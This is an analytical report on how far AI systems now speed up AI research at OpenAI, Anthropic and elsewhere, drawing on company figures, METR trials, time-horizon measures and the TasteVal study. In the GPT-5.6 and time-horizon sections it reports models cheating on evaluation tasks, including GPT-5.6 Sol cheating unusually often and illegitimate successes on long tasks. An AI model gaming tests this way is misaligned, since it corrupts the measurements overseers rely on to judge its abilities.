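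OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, and to analyse how the new model's behaviour differed from its predecessors'. Engineers used Codex to adapt the scaffold to the new model. It helped them find errors in how the scaffold assembled the model's context and work out why the system rarely reused earlier computation. People chose these tasks, and OpenAI did not estimate how much time this saved.

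In a post Willison quoted in February, an OpenAI engineer explained that the company trains Codex models with the scaffold present and shapes the scaffold around how the model plans and recovers from failure. An improvement to the scaffold can therefore also affect the next model's weights.

OpenAI's most detailed account of building software this way, Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), is about a different product. The team's rule was to write no code by hand. It started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and five months later Codex had written about a million lines, including tests and documentation, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

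Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and information it needed. When it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it. They let Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate that copy through a browser, and search its logs. Codex could then reproduce a bug and check its own fix. The engineers replaced one huge instruction file with a guide of about 100 lines that points to other documents. They also had Codex write automatic checks whose error messages include instructions for the agent on how to correct the mistake.

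Much of this is scaffold improvement, but unlike in Meta-Harness, the engineers diagnosed the faults and the model only wrote the fixes. The engineers also set priorities, turned users' comments into requirements and judged the results. They could review pull requests but did not have to, because agents did nearly all the reviewing.

Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote down its rules for good code and set background agents to look for violations.

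Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. No second team built the same product by hand, so this is an informed guess. Lopopolo also warns that Codex's ability to take a feature from a single prompt to a finished change depends on this repository's tools, and that nobody knows how well such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

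### Anthropic's figures

The most widely quoted numbers come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before the first release of Claude Code in February 2025.

Anthropic calculated this figure by attributing each merged line of code to Claude or to another source. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generate automatically. Its leaders have given estimates of 90 per cent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never enter the main codebase.

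At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. The company also says it doesn't reward employees for producing more lines.

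If the typical engineer merges eight times as many lines as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 80 per cent of them, the other 20 per cent is 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, since one employee reported writing none for about five months. Claude's share is therefore probably higher than 80 per cent, or automatically generated code has also grown.

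The third figure comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then available inside the company, compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

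The survey covered only the kinds of projects that employees would have worked on anyway, but some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were a real benefit, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to the job.

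### From writing code to doing research

Anthropic also reports results on a research task in which each new Claude model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't apply to real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speed-up.

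In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did only as well as the weak model alone, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

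Anthropic presents this as open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues, whose own agents failed at open-ended questions, list it among the tasks that a program can score. Both descriptions are partly right, since the agents were free to choose their methods but their goal was always to raise a score.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

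The researcher was already known to have chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but a model that made every decision would lose some of its gains by choosing worse where the researcher had chosen well.

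As Claude produces more code, human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose that writing code takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast. The engineer then works 1/(0.5 + 0.0625) ≈ 1.8 times as fast overall. A fourfold gain would require the same eightfold speed-up in 86 per cent of the work.

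Automatic review can help with part of this. In a test on past changes, Claude's reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai.

Anthropic responds to doubts about Claude's judgement by arguing that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. If so, the company would speed up even if people kept choosing the direction. Anthropic thinks the evidence points this way, and states that AI systems cannot yet design and develop their own successors.

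### A model that helped to train another model

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after initial training on large amounts of data, when developers teach a model particular skills and behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher used a loosely worded prompt in Codex to ask Sol to find the right training settings, choose the processors, start the training and check that everything was running properly.

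Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, soon explained that most of the training settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol's task was to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job. Liu thought this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two more weeks. On that estimate, Sol saved about four weeks of one person's work on a task whose main design decisions people had already made.

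OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assesses whether the company's models can dangerously accelerate their own development. Kirgis and colleagues point out that its 81 pages do not mention Sol's part in training Luna. The clearest case of an OpenAI model training another is therefore missing from the assessment where it would matter most, and outsiders cannot check how often people intervened or whether earlier attempts had failed.

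The system card reports tests of related skills, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra is cheaper than Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | 50.0 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Writing low-level programs for OpenAI's hardware | 29.3 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
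| Post-training small open-weight models | 38.8 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

These real bugs took experienced researchers hours or days to solve, so the improvement on them is probably useful in daily work. The third test's score is the percentage by which the model shortens the training time. Sol scored 9.7, far below both the best human solution, at 72.4, and Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up, which is equivalent to a score of 98. The two companies started from different code, so comparing their results is a poor way to judge which model is better at this work.

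OpenAI concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for self-improvement. It found that Sol and Terra often fall back on a few strategies in post-training and cannot yet reliably design and carry out a complete training method. This agrees with Liu's description of the work on Luna. METR also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It gave little weight to its own time-horizon measurement because Sol had cheated unusually often on the tasks.

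### Cheaper models and faster training

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that Sol had rewritten some of the low-level programs that run OpenAI's models. This and Sol's other work on such programs cut the cost of serving the models by 20 per cent. The same budget therefore pays for 25 per cent more use, including more test runs for agents.

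Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that predicts several tokens ahead so that Sol can check them all at once. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's structure, then started the training and dealt with hardware failures and instability. The new draft model made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient.

The same article describes changes to the scaffold behind Codex, such as loading tool descriptions only when the model needs them and limiting the length of tool outputs. It doesn't credit Sol with any of these changes. The largest gains OpenAI attributes to Sol are in work that can be clearly scored by speed or cost.

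Google DeepMind had reported a similar result in 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system made an important low-level program used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that program must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. The improvement fed back into the models AlphaEvolve runs on, but a 1 per cent saving is weak feedback.

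### What the companies do not report

A paper from the research organisation RAND, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, reviewed the evidence in October. Several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code, but none has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The paper found no systematic reporting, by AI companies or hardware makers, on how much AI is accelerating the work. Three kinds of information are missing:

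1. How much of the research and development AI does. Anthropic's share of merged lines covers only code, and leaves out the time people spend choosing experiments, interpreting results and reviewing.
2. How much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual share of research computing behind its 100-fold growth in internal coding. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent now. It also measures the cost of running the coding models, not of the experiments they design.
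3. How much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. OpenAI's savings on serving costs come closest, but they concern the cost of running a model rather than its abilities, and the company doesn't separate Sol's ideas from those of the engineers working with it.

OpenAI acknowledges that figures on AI use do not by themselves measure research progress. To be useful, a regular report would have to define its terms the same way each time. Anthropic's figures of 80 and 90 per cent, for example, count different kinds of code. The report would have to include failed projects, because a company that publishes only its successes can make an unreliable agent look dependable. It would also have to estimate what the same staff could have done with the previous model, or without AI.

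Some of this information is commercially sensitive, like the evidence that Anthropic redacted when METR estimated its pace, but an outside auditor could check it without publishing it. Sarma and colleagues also give a security reason to track what the agents do. The agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

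## Controlled measurements of the speed-up

Many of the companies' figures depend on employees' estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. Controlled studies instead measure the difference, either by giving people similar tasks with and without AI or by giving an AI and a person the same task. In the best-known trial, participants badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

### Programmers with and without AI

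*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

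The programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The models were those of early 2025, and the programmers were experts in code they already knew well. The error in their estimates is more relevant today, because productivity surveys rely on the same kind of judgement, often from people who haven't recently worked without AI.

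METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer agents, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and by 4 per cent for the 47 new participants. The confidence intervals run from a 38 per cent reduction in time to a 9 per cent increase for the returning programmers, and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones, so both include no effect.

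METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the trial never recorded those savings. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

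This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who benefit most from it are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering running shorter experiments with better pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

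METR's best-known measure avoids this difficulty, because the people and the AI work separately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors first attempt each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* the agent's time horizon, the curve can be written as

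$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, an agent with a horizon of 12 hours has an 80 per cent chance on a task that takes a person 3 hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the tasks were too easy to give a precise figure, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

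*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

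Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others, so a constant doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

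An agent with a 12-hour time horizon cannot take over 12 hours of an employee's work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents succeed on 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that take people two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

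Part of this gap may come from how the two sides count hours. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, and an insider might finish the same job much faster. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Naam's objection therefore has some force even after allowing for the difference in how hours are counted.

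### Choosing experiments

Research also takes taste, the skill of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured taste separately from coding. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The expert or model being tested only described experiments. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, always wrote the code, ran it on one GPU and reported the results. Each run could use up to 40 hours of GPU time over at most 120 hours.

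The main measure is the compute multiplier,

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

where each *C* is the processor time needed to reach the same score. If the best expert on a task needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, who had to design and interpret their experiments without AI.

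Until December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The quality of the final results, measured against the best expert's result, shows no such acceleration and has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

The two trends are compatible if results improve slowly late in a run. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1, and each doubling of processor time adds 0.1 to a model's score. A model that finishes at 1.1 reached the expert's score halfway through, so its multiplier is 2. One that finishes at 1.2 reached it after a quarter of the time, so its multiplier is 4. A small improvement in the final score then looks like a large saving in computing. The saving is valuable to a company short of chips, but the final score is probably a better guide to whether a loop can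 keep finding improvements.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

TasteVal provides little direct evidence about scaffolds. Every expert and model used the same coding agent in the same scaffold, so the rise in the multiplier reflects better choices of experiment rather than better coding tools. A designer model needs the same skill to choose a scaffold change, test it and interpret the score, although the tasks Jaffe and Sherburn describe don't include scaffold design. Because they fixed the coding agent, TasteVal also can't measure how much a better coding scaffold would speed up research.

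In their side experiments, as in the comparisons of hand-built scaffolds, the clearest differences were in cost. When Opus 4.8 planned the experiments and wrote the code itself in Claude Code, its runs cost about half as much as when it worked through the separate coding agent, and its multiplier was 0.80 rather than 0.84. A small scaffold change that reused earlier computation cut the planning model's costs about fivefold without affecting performance. A scaffold that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran cost 53 per cent more and multiplied its efficiency by 1.38, equivalent to 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend, but the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect.

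Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness the models shared with the designers in scaffold searches. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between repeated runs, and ignored single improvements smaller than that variation.

Good automatic scoring appeared to help the models a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with had the scores while they worked. The test also didn't require choosing which problem to study, which agents have done poorly in METR's evaluation-design task and in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

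None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The experts invented nothing new either, so these tasks evidently reward good use of existing ideas.

Models did less well where people had already used up the easier ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people now need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training another 1 per cent faster. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

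METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement. The AI produces more improvement than the person only when the budget is smaller than this. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human costs are rough estimates, and the test predates Opus 5.5. But the later rounds of a self-improvement loop would resemble this test more than a fresh task, because they also start from something already well optimised.

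### From part of the work to the whole

Each of these studies covers one kind of work. Suppose a research project takes ten months, half of it spent on coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole project becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast. It now takes 6.25 months, of which coding takes 1.25, so speeding up the coding further could save at most 1.25 months.

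Suppose the other half is spent waiting for computing experiments. Faster coding doesn't shorten this wait, but choosing better experiments can. The last row of the table assumes that Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 applies to the whole wait.

| Change | Coding (months) | Waiting (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Coding 4 times as fast | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 | 1.6 |
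| Coding takes no time | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Coding 4 times as fast, and better experiments | 1.25 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The table assumes that researchers don't write code while experiments run. If they already write the code for one experiment while another runs, the original project takes only five months, and faster coding alone saves no time.

The main objection to this calculation is that people shift their work toward tasks that have become faster. Programmers in METR's second trial said they attempted different kinds of task with agents, and some worked on something else while an agent ran. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one researcher at Anthropic credited promising discoveries to people's ability to "spam 10 ideas at Claude".

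If coding takes half of researchers' time and becomes four times faster, the overall gain depends on how far coding can replace their other work. If the two must stay in fixed proportions, researchers become 1.6 times as productive. If coding could fully replace the other work, they would only code and become four times as productive. With the square-root formula for combining labour and experiments, the gain would be √4 = 2. Reorganising the work doesn't create more chips, however, and testing ten ideas takes more computing than testing one, unless researchers also use the faster coding to make their experiments smaller or more efficient.

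Reorganisation can also make AI seem more helpful than it is, because nobody would have done some of the extra work by hand, such as Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value in a survey published in May. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis) reports that, by their own estimates, technical workers found AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable.

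### The pace of a whole company

The loop's speed depends on overall progress, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) compares the company with its own past. It is not a controlled experiment, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to serve as a control. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's index of benchmark scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison includes three unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

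METR estimated that the overall pace of progress had doubled, with about 80 per cent of the increase due to AI. On those figures, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI made progress about 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls in October, employees reported a far larger effect, putting their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

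The two figures could both be correct. If AI made 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.7. The figures also use different baselines, since the employees imagined having no AI, whereas METR compared the present with a period when staff already had some. But after the 2025 trial, there is little reason to accept the 12-fold figure without further evidence.

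Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord disputes the doubling because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez also reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. The scores were the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, so outsiders can't assess the rest.

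Another objection is that reasoning training, rather than coding agents, may have caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled that year, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly about a year later, possibly because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

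METR thought that a breakthrough or a burst of hiring might have started Anthropic's acceleration, but that neither could explain why it lasted. That argument is weaker against a new training method as the cause, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. The timing fits either a new training method or growing help from AI, because Claude became able to code alone for hours at about the same time. If the cause was a new training method, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should stay at roughly its new pace, whereas growing help from AI should keep speeding it up unless something else becomes the bottleneck.
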